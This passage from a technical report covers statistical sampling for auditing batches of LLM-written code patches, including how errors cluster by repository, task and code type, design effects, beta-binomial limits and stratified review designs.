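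Much of the difference between repositories seems to come from the difficulty of their tasks. Qiu sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels by how many of the other systems had solved them. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the median ρ fell to 0.012. For the same system, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points. So there's little sign that models do worse on particular repositories for reasons other than task difficulty, such as unfamiliar conventions.

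ρ may not be this low everywhere. All 12 repositories are open-source Python projects, and nearly half the tasks (231 of 500) come from Django. A company's batch might combine a mobile app, a payment system and 20-year-old C code, which probably differ more from one another than these repositories do. A model is also likely to be more familiar with public code than with private code. Qiu warns that ρ is specific to a particular model and benchmark, and that many of the 129 systems share a model or agent program.

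Even a ρ of 0.034 could matter in a batch with few errors. If 5% of patches are wrong overall, this ρ means that error rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across repositories. Some repositories could then have almost no wrong patches, while others have at least twice the average rate.

### Patches for the same type of code

The most direct evidence on code types comes from *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), which tested 319 patches for 64 security vulnerabilities in Java programs. A Gemini model wrote five patches for each vulnerability, and one patch dropped out because of a timeout. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in others, so it isn't clear which version wrote the patches. A patch counted as correct if it compiled, blocked a known attack and passed the program's ordinary tests. Only 79 patches (24.8%) did all three.

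The paper gives rates for the six vulnerability types with at least 20 patches each. Dividing a type's patch count by five gives the number of separate vulnerabilities of that type.

| Type of vulnerability | Vulnerabilities | Patches | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 8 | 40 | 45% |
| XML external entities (a file makes the program load outside data) | 5 | 25 | 40% |
| Path traversal (a user reaches files outside the allowed folder) | 5 | 25 | 20% |
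| Cross-site scripting (an attacker inserts code into a web page) | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions | 4 | 20 | 15% |
| Input validation | 8 | 40 | 0% |

The range from 0% to 45% is weaker evidence of clustering by type than it appears, because patches for the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. The 18 correct patches for infinite loops, for example, could all have come from four easy vulnerabilities out of the eight. If the 180 patches in the table were independent, a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected by chance, would find differences this large less than once in 10,000 times. If the five patches for each vulnerability always had the same result, the table would contain only 36 independent results, and differences this large would arise by chance about one time in three. The actual probability is somewhere between these two, and probably closer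 to one in three, given how strongly repeated runs agreed in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

Differences between types may also reflect difficulty. Al-Maamari found that the model did worse on vulnerabilities that human developers had needed a larger patch to fix, while the length and complexity of the vulnerable code made no clear difference. If input-validation problems need larger fixes, the type of problem may matter less than the size of the fix.

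Qiu found this kind of overlap in MATH-500, a benchmark of competition math problems. Grouping the problems by both subject and difficulty level gave a ρ of 0.40. Level alone gave 0.26, and subject gave 0.18 among problems of the same level, so subject mattered even after allowing for difficulty, but much less than the 0.40 might imply. As with the templates, these figures average several attempts at each problem and would be lower for single attempts. There appears to be no similar breakdown for types of code.

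There is more evidence on programming languages, but it is less direct. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) studied 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed when run. Seven models wrote the programs in four languages to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems.

| Language | Failed to compile | Crashed when run | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 | 40% |
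| C | 12,304 | 9,135 | 25% |
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 | 18% |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 | 18% |

The models attempted the same problems in every language, so the counts suggest that they had the most trouble with Rust. The counts aren't quite error rates, since the models could retry some failed programs, which may have raised the counts for the harder languages. The collection also leaves out every program that ran but gave a wrong answer.

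The kinds of error also differ sharply between languages and models. With ordinary prompts, missing imports made up 57% of the compilation errors in C++ but only 8% in Java. In C++, they made up 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compilation errors but only one of 102 for the open model GPT-oss:120b.

Most of these mistakes would never reach a reviewer, because a patch that doesn't compile can't pass its tests. Some languages also expose errors that others hide, which matters more for a batch of test-passing patches. Numeric overflow, in which a result is too large for the space set aside for it, caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but at most 5.4% in C, C++ and Java. Rust's checks stop the program when an overflow occurs. In the other three languages, the program usually continues with a wrong number, so the same mistake could pass a test that didn't check that case.

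A model that has learned a common mistake from public code could repeat it wherever the same pattern comes up, so its errors might cluster by type of code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on completing lines of Java that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the original ones, perhaps because the models had seen the faulty versions in training. The models were also less accurate on some constructs, such as method calls and return statements. The researchers judged each completion by its similarity to the old and corrected lines, without running it, so the percentages may not carry over to whole patches.

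### Failing the tests and getting past them

A patch gets into a batch only if it passes its tests, so the batch's error rate depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well the tests catch its mistakes. The type of code with the most benchmark failures therefore may not have the most wrong patches in the batch.

| | Repository A | Repository B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches written | 40 | 10 |
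| Wrong patches the tests catch | 38 | 2 |
| Patches that enter the batch | 62 | 98 |
| Wrong patches in the batch | 2 (3.2%) | 8 (8.2%) |

The model does much worse on repository A, but a patch in the batch is more likely to be wrong if it comes from repository B. Errors in the batch can therefore be unevenly spread even when ρ for benchmark failures is low. For example, two repositories could have identical failure rates but tests of very different quality.

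Benchmarks also fail some correct patches. Jiang and colleagues examined all 243 failures in their experiment and judged that 40 of them (16.5%) were plausible, correct solutions. They failed because they broke a requirement that the task didn't mention or used a different format. In one case, a model stored a number as text, which produced the same web page, but the test required a number. If some projects have stricter tests of this kind, their failures will look like a weakness of the model.

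In Al-Maamari's results, 33 of the 112 patches (29%) that compiled and passed the programs' ordinary tests still left the program open to attack. For permissions, the paper's percentages imply that about seven out of ten such patches did. The difference is large, but all seven could have been attempts to fix the same two vulnerabilities.

The next table sets the benchmark results beside what is known about wrong patches that pass.

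| What the patches share | Failures in benchmark tests | Wrong patches that passed ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | ρ of 0.70 to 0.88 for repeated runs of one model, from Jiang and colleagues' counts | ρ between 0.18 and 0.79 across ten agent setups, from Team Atlanta's totals |
| The same repository | Median ρ of 0.034, or 0.012 at similar difficulty (Qiu) | No published estimate found |
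| The same type of vulnerability | 55% to 100% of patches not correct, with four to eight vulnerabilities per type (Al-Maamari) | About 70% for permissions and 29% overall, from the same study |

A team can safely assume that errors cluster strongly if its batch contains several patches for one task, and they probably also do if many tasks are near-copies of each other. Weak clustering by repository is a reasonable starting assumption for Python projects like those in SWE-bench, but it is only a guess for wrong patches that pass their tests. A team can also expect error rates to differ somewhat between types of code, but the evidence isn't good enough to predict how large the differences will be or which types a new model will get wrong most often.

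## When does clustering break the bound, and when does it not?

If a team draws a simple random sample from a fixed list of patches, its upper limit on the list's error rate is valid however the errors cluster. Clustering can make the limit unreliable if the team uses it to judge a single type of code, draws the sample in groups (such as ten patches from each of six repositories), or applies the result to patches the model hasn't written yet.

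### Why a random sample protects the limit

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 patches are ordinary, and 19 of them (1%) are wrong. The other 100 change concurrent code, in which parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with one another, and 60 of those are wrong. The batch then contains 79 wrong patches, an error rate of 3.95%, and about three quarters of the wrong patches are among the 5% that change concurrent code.

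In a simple random sample, every possible set of 59 patches has the same chance of selection. The chance of a clean sample is therefore the number of sets that avoid all 79 wrong patches, divided by the number of all sets:

C(1921, 59) / C(2000, 59) ≈ 9%.

This formula depends on how many patches are wrong but not on which ones. If the 79 errors were scattered evenly over the batch, the chance of a clean sample would still be 9%. At the tolerable rate, with 100 wrong patches in the batch, a sample of 59 is clean 4.6% of the time whether the errors are scattered or fill the whole concurrency group, so the overreliance risk stays below 5%.

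Clustering makes the neighbors of a wrong patch more likely to be wrong, but the next patch in a random sample is usually not a neighbor, since it can come from anywhere in the batch. If the first patch drawn is wrong, 78 of the remaining 1,999 are wrong, so the chance that the second is wrong falls from 3.95% to 3.90%, however the 79 errors are arranged.

A team that gets a clean sample from this batch will report a limit of 5%, and the limit will be correct.

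### Fixed patches or random draws from a process?

This argument treats every patch as already correct or wrong, even though nobody knows which until someone reads it. Chance enters only through which patches are selected. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* describes testing a herd in the same way: each animal's result is a fixed but unknown constant, and if vets test every animal, no uncertainty remains. Statisticians call this design-based inference. *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman and notes that it makes no assumptions about how the values are distributed. Many standard design-based intervals rely on a normal approximation, but the hypergeometric limit doesn't.

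The alternative is model-based inference, where "model" means a probability model, not a language model. According to *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses*, this approach sets aside the finite population and assumes that the data come from an infinite process. The analyst wants to learn about that process and treats the observed items as examples of what it can produce.

People who run benchmarks usually want the second kind of answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions came from an infinite, unseen "super-population", so that the score measures an underlying skill. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent draws, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors for them. These start from the usual standard error and add a term for each pair of questions in the same group, which is positive if both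 scores are on the same side of the average.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, adjusting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains the same math problems in several languages, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a team shouldn't widen its limit just because errors cluster. It says the need to adjust depends on how the researcher drew the sample and, in an experiment, assigned the treatments. If neither was done in groups, the researcher should not adjust for clustering, even if the adjustment would change the result.

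Abadie and colleagues created an artificial population of ten million units in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome in half of the groups and lowered it in the other half, so the groups differed sharply. In a random sample of 1% of the units, the ordinary standard error of the average effect was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. When they repeated the draw 10,000 times, the ordinary 95% intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were much too wide.

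The two recommendations answer different questions, so they don't really conflict. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026), which is about software that sorts texts into categories, suggests choosing between them based on whether anyone will use the software on texts outside the collection that the labeled sample came from. A team deciding whether to merge 2,000 listed patches only needs to know about those patches, so it doesn't need to adjust its limit, even if several of its 59 random patches come from the same repository. A team that wants to know how good the model is at writing patches in general is drawing conclusions about patches outside the list, so it does need to adjust.

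### What the limit leaves out about one type of code

The 5% limit applies to the average fault rate across the batch, so one type of patch can far exceed it. In the example, 60% of the concurrency patches are faulty, and the team could follow its own rule correctly, accept the batch, and merge 60 broken concurrency patches.

The sample contains very little evidence about concurrency patches. A random sample of 59 includes about three on average, but a clean sample averages only 1.2, because samples with more of them are less likely to be clean. About 28% of clean samples include none. The resulting limits on the error rate for concurrency patches are valid but too high to be much use. With one correct concurrency patch, the 95% upper limit is 95%, and with three it is 63%.

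The method is therefore valid for a single type of code if the team calculates the limit from the reviewed patches of that type, but not if it uses the limit for the whole batch. Using the batch limit is most tempting after a clean sample, when no wrong patch has drawn attention to the problem. In the other 91% of samples, the team finds at least one error, and about three quarters of the errors it can find are in concurrency patches. If the team investigates the cause of each error, as auditors do, it has a good chance of discovering the problem with concurrency patches.

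### Samples drawn in groups

To review 60 randomly chosen patches, a team might have to set up and learn dozens of projects. It could save time by picking six repositories at random and reading ten patches from each. But the 60 patches would then no longer be a simple random sample, and whether the bound holds would depend on how the errors are spread across repositories.

Suppose the 2,000 patches come from 20 repositories with 100 patches each. One repository holds all the concurrency patches, and each of the others has one wrong patch. If we choose six repositories at random and check ten random patches from each, we have a 70% chance of missing the concurrency repository. In that case, each group of ten has a 90% chance of containing no wrong patches, and the chance that all 60 patches are correct is 53%. Overall, the grouped sample contains no wrong patches 37% of the time, compared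 with 9% for a simple random sample of 60.

Now suppose all 100 concurrency patches are wrong. The batch's error rate rises to 5.95%, above the tolerable rate of 5%. A simple random sample of 60 would be clean only 2.4% of the time, but the grouped sample would still be clean 37% of the time. The team thought its overreliance risk was below 5%, but for this batch it is 37%.

The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, which Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define as the variance under group sampling divided by the variance under simple random sampling. It follows from the intraclass correlation ρ. Suppose a team reviews m patches from one group, and let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of a single outcome. If the outcomes were independent, the number of wrong patches would have a variance of m·v. But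 each patch is also correlated with the m − 1 others, which adds ρ·v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The design effect is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is zero, the design effect is 1 and grouping loses no information. If ρ is one, it equals m, so ten patches from a group provide no more information than one. The effective sample size is the number of patches reviewed divided by the design effect.

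Qiu's data give two values of ρ: 0.037 for tasks from the same repository, estimated from ten systems' results, and 0.74 for math problems made from the same template. With six groups of ten, the design effects are 1.33 and 7.66, so 60 reviews are equivalent to about 45 and 8 independent ones, respectively. The formula for a clean sample, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), then gives upper limits of 6.4% and 32%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent reviews.

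A team that reviews ten attempts at each of six tasks can also use the row for 0.74 in the next table as a fair guide, because one model's repeated attempts cluster about as strongly. Kaur shows why the unit of counting matters, using the published safety results for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers scored five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, but not the rate among the 1,640 responses, which is closer to what users experience.

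### Why the effective sample size is only a rough guide

The design effect describes how much the count of wrong patches varies, but the limit for a clean sample depends on the chance that the count is exactly zero. Two sampling methods can have the same variance but different chances of a zero count. The effective sample size is also rarely a whole number, while the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur therefore calls substituting the effective sample size into the formula a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

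In a beta-binomial model, each group has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and variance ρp(1 − p). Let s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. After i correct patches from a group, the chance that the next one is correct is

(s(1 − p) + i) / (s + i).

Multiplying this for i = 0 to m − 1 gives the chance that all m patches from a group are correct. Raising the product to the power of the number of groups gives the chance that the whole sample is correct. The upper limit is the value of p that makes that chance 5%. There is no simple formula for p, but a spreadsheet's goal-seek function can find it.

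The expression also shows why reviewing extra patches from the same group adds almost no information when clustering is strong. If p is 5% and ρ is 0.74, the first patch from a group is correct 95% of the time. If the first is correct, the second is correct 98.7% of the time. After nine correct patches, the tenth is correct 99.8% of the time, so the reviewer has almost no chance of finding an error in it.

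| ρ within groups | Effective sample size of 60 reviews | Limit from the effective sample size | Limit from the beta-binomial model | Chance of a clean sample if 5% of patches are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.037 | 45 | 6.4% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.10 | 32 | 9.1% | 7.0% | 12% |
| 0.74 | 8 | 32% | 25% | 57% |

The beta-binomial model also gives the chances in the last column. If ρ is 0.74, a team that accepts a batch after 60 clean reviews will accept more than half of the batches in which 5% of the patches are wrong.

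The effective sample size gives higher limits than the beta-binomial model here, but that model assumes the groups' error rates follow a beta distribution. For a given ρ, the limit is highest when some groups have no errors and the rest all share one high error rate. It is then 5.9% for a ρ of 0.037 and 32.4% for a ρ of 0.74. The second figure is slightly above the limit from the effective sample size, so using the effective sample size is not always cautious enough.

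Health researchers have studied this problem because they often sample households by village. Hund and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the risks in vaccination surveys, including a survey with six groups of ten. The beta-binomial model and a similar model gave nearly the same risks, but the method based on the effective sample size sometimes differed because of rounding. For one plan, the chance of passing an area with only 75% coverage was 16.9% by that method and 8.8% under the beta-binomial model.

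A harder problem is that ρ may change with the error rate. Hund and colleagues found that neither ρ nor the spread between groups stayed constant in real surveys. For patches, these two assumptions could give substantially different results. At a failure rate of 30%, a ρ of 0.037 means that repositories' failure rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the spread stayed that wide while the average fell to 5%, ρ would be about 0.16. A ρ estimated from benchmark failures is therefore a weak basis for a limit on rare errors.

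More reviews from the same groups can't fully make up for having few groups. With six groups and a ρ of 0.74, the effective sample size cannot exceed 6/0.74, or about 8, however many patches the team reads in each group. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, found the same limit when they planned checks on household records kept by health workers in Rwanda. One household from each of 20 workers was enough. With only two workers and a ρ of 0.1, they needed 68 households from each, or 136 in all. At a ρ of 0.15, no number of households from two workers would have been enough.

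These calculations assume that the chosen groups are a small share of all the groups in the batch. If the batch comes from only six repositories and the team samples all six, it can't miss a bad repository. Qiu found a weaker form of this effect in samples of 40 coding tasks. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories, out of ten that had enough tasks, gave scores that varied 4% less than those from 40 random tasks. Taking 20 from each of two repositories gave scores that varied 25% more, so the 40 tasks were about as precise as 26 random ones.

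### Why a grouped sample can't reveal its own weakness

A team that has drawn its sample in groups can try to measure the clustering from the sample itself, which works well with many groups but badly with few. Qiu drew 1,000 sets of 100 math problems in each of four ways and checked how often a 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool.

| How the 100 problems were chosen | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
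|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 templates | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 from each of 50 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 5 from each of 20 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 from each of 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was 13 to 14 points wide in every case, although the scores varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole templates to see how much the score changes, did better.

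This method also fails when there are very few groups. For samples of 40 coding tasks, the intervals from resampling whole repositories had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. If all the tasks come from one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Clustered standard errors have the same weakness because they also estimate the differences between groups from the groups in the sample, and there is only one comparison to use with two repositories and none with one.

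Estimating ρ from other data did work. Qiu used separate math problems, or other systems' results on the coding tasks, and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% for the grouped math samples and to 94% or 95% for the coding ones, even with one repository. Coverage was as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A batch normally has one patch per task, so the better results are the relevant ones. But they concern two-sided intervals for benchmark scores, and a one-sided limit on rare errors is probably harder to get right.

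The problem is worst when every reviewed patch is correct. Every term in the clustered standard error is then zero, so the formula gives zero, as the Wald method does. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues had to exclude simulated samples with no errors from their estimates of ρ, because ρ can't be estimated from such samples. A team that finds no errors in a grouped sample can't tell whether errors are rare or whether it happened to pick the good groups.

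Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, with priors for both the success rate and the amount of clustering. In their simulations of small grouped samples, it was the only method with the right coverage at every size. However, they generated the test data from the method's own priors, which gave it an advantage. The prior also assumes strong clustering, with a median ρ of about 0.59. After a clean sample, a team's limit would depend heavily on that assumption.

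Anglin tests a simpler correction, which shrinks the effective sample size further when there are few groups. In simulations with about 30 texts from each of 20 authors and a ρ near 0.1, it raised the coverage of one adjusted interval from 93.0% to 94.7%. For six groups of ten with a ρ of 0.037, a one-sided version would cut the effective sample size from 45 to 30 and raise the limit for a clean sample from 6.4% to 9.5%. The correction allows for error in estimating ρ from the sample, so it isn't strictly right for a ρ taken from elsewhere, but the difference gives an idea of how much precision a team loses by relying on six groups.

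### Patches the model hasn't written yet

A random sample from this month's list doesn't put any limit on next month's error rate. Suppose the model, the prompt and the tests stay the same, but concurrency work grows from 5% of the patches to 30%. The error rate becomes

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 1% = 18.7%,

or 374 wrong patches in a batch of 2,000. The model is no worse at either kind of work. Even a small change in the mix could matter, because the rate passes 5% once concurrency patches make up 6.8% of the batch, or 136 patches instead of 100.

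The team can't fix this by reweighting its old results, because a clean sample usually contains only one or two concurrency patches. If it contains one, the upper limit on that type's error rate is 95%. With concurrency patches at 30% of next month's batch, their errors alone could push the batch's error rate above 28% and still be consistent with the sample.

Kaur makes the same point about safety tests in general terms. A clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the rate of harm on another, unless some assumption connects the two. The harm could all come from kinds of prompts that the test almost never samples but users send all the time.

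Changing the prompt can affect the error rate as much as changing the tasks. In the 1Password experiment, the same two models fixed far fewer vulnerabilities when given wrong guidance. Changing the projects' tests can also affect the error rate, because it changes which wrong patches get into the batch.

A new model version could change the error rate for every type of code at once, and not always in the same direction. An update might cut the error rate for concurrency patches from 60% to 10%, which would look like a large improvement on hard problems, but raise the rate for ordinary patches from 1% to 5%. With the original mix of tasks, the batch's error rate would then rise from 3.95% to 5.25%.

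Even if nothing changes, the error rate will vary by chance from month to month, and clustering makes it vary more. Suppose the long-run rate is 5%, ρ is 0.037 for patches from the same repository, and each month's batch contains 100 patches from each of 20 new repositories. The monthly rate will have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, twice what it would be with independent errors. Reading all 2,000 of this month's patches would not reduce that variation. Miller's clustered standard errors are suitable here because the team wants to learn about the process that produces the batches.

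### Does a language model resemble an automated control?

Auditors also need conclusions about periods they haven't fully tested. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period under audit. For patches, that means waiting until the period is over and sampling from the complete list. But an auditor often tests a control in the autumn and reports on it as of December. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control, the auditor should decide what further evidence the remaining months require, based on the results so far, the length of time left, and whether the control may have changed.

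For fully automated controls, the standard goes further and allows benchmarking. An auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, provided that the control hasn't changed and the company's general safeguards over its programs, such as limits on who can alter them, remain effective. The PCAOB reasons that automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. A program that blocks unapproved payments will apply the same rule every time, while a clerk may forget to check for approval.

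A language model has some of the same advantages. Fatigue, boredom and staff turnover don't affect it, and a given version doesn't change. If benchmarking were appropriate for language models, a team could review one batch carefully and rely on the result until the next version.

However, the baseline works for an ordinary program because the program applies a known rule to similar transactions. If it correctly blocks one unapproved invoice, auditors have good reason to expect it to block the next. A language model gets a new problem with each task, and a correct fix to a calendar is little evidence that it can fix a deadlock, in which two parts of a program wait for each other forever. Its output can also vary when it repeats the same task, as the repeated runs in the GitHub study showed. In this respect, a language model is more like a clerk who usually gets things right, and auditors test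 a clerk's work by sampling.

It can also be difficult to verify that the model hasn't changed. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. But a vendor that hosts a model can change it, and the customer may have no way to inspect the changes. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can at least confirm that the model file is identical, but it would also have to check the prompt, the agent program and the tools. These correspond to the tables and parameters that the PCAOB warns about, such as interest rates that a correct program reads from a file.

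The standard's example of when to test again is the closest match to the concurrency problem. A company designs an automated control on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts. When negative amounts later appear, the control stops being effective even though nobody has changed the program. Similarly, a team could keep the same model, prompt and tools while its new tasks shift toward code the model handles badly.

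For sampling purposes, a language model is probably closer to a person than to an automated control. A team can fix the model version and prompt to rule out two causes of change, and start sampling over if either is updated. But it still needs a new random sample for each batch, because an unchanged model can have a very different error rate on different work.

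## How should the sample be designed when errors cluster?

If a team can tell in advance which patches are most likely to be wrong, or would do the most harm, it should read all of those and sample the rest. The PCAOB gives auditors the same advice for testing recorded amounts. They should individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement alone could reach the tolerable amount. They may then split the other items into relatively homogeneous groups, for example by recorded value, and sample each group, which can reduce the number of items they need to examine.

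### Reading the riskiest patches in full

In the batch from the last section, 60 of the 100 concurrency patches and 19 of the 1,900 ordinary ones are wrong. The team doesn't know these numbers, but it can find the concurrency patches by searching the code for threads and locks. Reading all 100 takes 50 hours. Reading a random sample of 59 from the other 1,900 takes another 30 hours, and if all 59 are correct, the team can be 95% confident that at most 92 of the 1,900 are wrong.

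Whether the batch passes then depends on whether the team fixes the 60 wrong patches it has found. The PCAOB has auditors add the errors from fully examined items to those projected from the sample. For the batch as the model wrote it, the limit is therefore 60 + 92 = 152 wrong patches, or 7.6%, above the tolerable rate of 5%. If the team fixes all 60, the limit for the repaired batch is 92 patches, or 4.6%.

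The 60% error rate among concurrency patches can't be projected onto the other patches. The GAO requires auditors to record whether they drew a sample or made a selection that is "not representative of, and not projectable to, the population". If they made a selection, they must also explain why the untested items need no further work. Here the random sample of 59 provides that explanation.

Reviewing every concurrency patch is worthwhile mainly because the team can fix the errors it finds. A simple random sample of the same size, 159 patches, would include only about six wrong patches. Full review also removes the sampling error for concurrency patches, though the reviewer may still miss some of the wrong ones.

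### Sampling each type separately

If the team can't afford to read all 100 concurrency patches, it can treat them as a stratum, a group that it samples separately. Let W be a stratum's share of the batch and p̂ the share of its reviewed patches that are wrong. The estimate for the whole batch is the weighted sum

p̂₁W₁ + p̂₂W₂ + …

The variance of this estimate is the sum, over the strata, of

W² · (1 − n/N) · S²/n,

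where n is the number of patches reviewed in the stratum, N is the number it contains, and S² is the variance of the outcomes within it, which is close to p(1 − p). Differences between strata don't appear in the formula. If most of the variation in a batch is between types of code, stratifying by type removes most of the sampling error.

Proportional allocation divides the reviews among the strata in proportion to their shares of the batch. Neyman allocation, which minimizes the variance of the estimate, makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to W × S. S is about 0.10 for the ordinary patches and 0.49 for the concurrency patches, so concurrency patches are sampled at about five times the rate of ordinary ones. The table compares the designs for 100 reviews.

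| Design | Ordinary patches reviewed | Concurrency patches reviewed | Standard deviation of the estimate, in points | Simple random reviews with the same precision | Upper limit if all 100 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 95 | About 5 | 1.9 | 100 | 3.0% |
| Proportional | 95 | 5 | 1.4 | 170 | 3.0% |
| Neyman | 79 | 21 | 1.1 | 253 | 3.5% |

Proportional allocation loses almost no precision, even if the strata have the same error rate. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) analyzes when stratification can raise the variance. With six equal strata in a batch of 2,000, the increase is at most about 0.3%.

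Neyman allocation is riskier because the team has to guess the error rates first. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems. They had human verdicts on 1,000 answers per system but let each sampling method use only 250 of them. Allocating reviews by an automatic grader's confidence, rather than proportionally, cut the mean squared error by as much as 49.5% but raised it by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the grader rated one group of answers as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that group's reviews from 25 to five, even though people had rejected 23% of those answers.

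A small trial review can replace the guess, but when Liu and colleagues used early results to allocate the later reviews and then pooled all the results, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional allocation, which is probably the best choice for a few dozen patches too.

### The upper limit for a stratified sample

An exact upper limit is harder to calculate for a stratified sample, because many combinations of error rates in the strata produce the same overall rate. A batch could be 5% wrong because 5% of each type is wrong, or because all the concurrency patches are wrong and the rest are correct. The limit has to hold for the least favorable combination. This is a research problem even with two strata, and *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) is one of several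 papers about it.

With proportional allocation, the team can avoid the problem by using the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1956 that unequal error rates make very low error counts less likely than a single common rate would, so the ordinary limit remains valid and slightly cautious. For example, a sample of 56 ordinary and three concurrency patches from the unrepaired batch would be clean 3.5% of the time, compared with 9% for a simple random sample of 59.

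The standard upper limit on the error rate can be too low when reviews aren't allocated in proportion to the batch. Suppose a team reviews 100 patches, split 79 to 21, and finds no errors. In the worst case, all the errors in the batch are among the ordinary patches, which received less than their proportional share of the reviews. The limit is then 3.5% instead of 3.0%. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but it doesn't give the lowest limit when every reviewed patch is correct.

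General formulas for stratified samples work poorly when errors are rare. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) gives the textbook interval, a stratified version of the Wald interval. Like the ordinary Wald interval, it has zero width when the sample contains no errors. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, uses an inequality that is valid for any sample size. Adapted to a one-sided limit on yes-or-no outcomes, the inequality gives an upper limit of 12.2% on the error rate after 100 proportionally allocated reviews find no errors.

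Another valid method is to divide the 5% risk among the strata, calculate a limit for each, and add the weighted limits. With six equal strata and 59 clean reviews in each, this gives a limit of 7.8% for the whole batch, compared with 0.8% if the same 354 reviews are treated as one proportional sample. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes a better approach by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, who also consider adding separate limits needlessly conservative. They test each combination of stratum error rates that would make the overall rate too high, and multiply the evidence from the strata instead of adding their limits.

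### What separate guarantees cost

To show that each of six types of code is less than 5% wrong, the team needs 59 clean reviews per type, or 354 in all, which take 177 hours. If the batch of 2,000 is split evenly, each type has about 333 patches, and the exact formula reduces this to 53 reviews per type, or 318 in all. The team still has to review most of the patches in a small type, such as 31 in a type with only 40.

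These figures allow a 5% risk for each type separately. If the team merges each type as soon as its own sample is clean, and 5% of the patches in each of the six types are wrong, there is a 26% chance that it will merge at least one type. To keep that chance below 5%, the team needs 93 clean reviews per type, or 558 in all. If it merges nothing unless all six samples are clean, 59 reviews per type are enough, because a batch with at least one type that is 5% or more wrong has less than a 5% chance of passing.

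Few teams will want to spend 177 hours on this. It usually makes more sense to establish a separate limit on the error rate for one or two types where errors would cause serious trouble, and to accept a limit on the average error rate for the rest.

### Types that turn up during the review

A team may not know which types of patch matter until it starts reviewing them. Suppose a random sample of 60 contains three wrong patches, and all three handle time zones. Time zones may be a real weakness of the model, but any three patches are likely to have something in common if a reviewer looks at enough features. The error rate among the sampled time-zone patches will also look too high, because the reviewer chose that group because of the errors in it.

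The team can check by writing a rule that identifies time-zone patches without reading them, such as a search for certain library calls, and applying it to the whole list. It can then read all the matching patches or draw a new random sample from them. The new sample gives a valid limit for that type, because the team chose the type before seeing those results. The original sample still gives a valid limit for the whole batch.

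Post-stratification uses known group sizes to adjust a simple random sample after the team has drawn it. Suppose a sample of 60 happens to include six concurrency patches, of which four are wrong, and 54 ordinary patches, all correct. The sample rate is 4/60, or 6.7%. But concurrency patches make up 10% of the sample and only 5% of the batch, so the adjusted estimate is

0.05 × 4/6 + 0.95 × 0/54 = 3.3%.

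The adjustment corrects for an unlucky mix of patches, but not for a type that is missing from the sample. A sample of 60 has about a 4% chance of including no concurrency patches. If the sample contains no errors, the adjustment changes nothing, because every group's estimated error rate is zero. The team should choose the groups before looking at the errors, as it would with strata.

### Weighting the sample by possible harm

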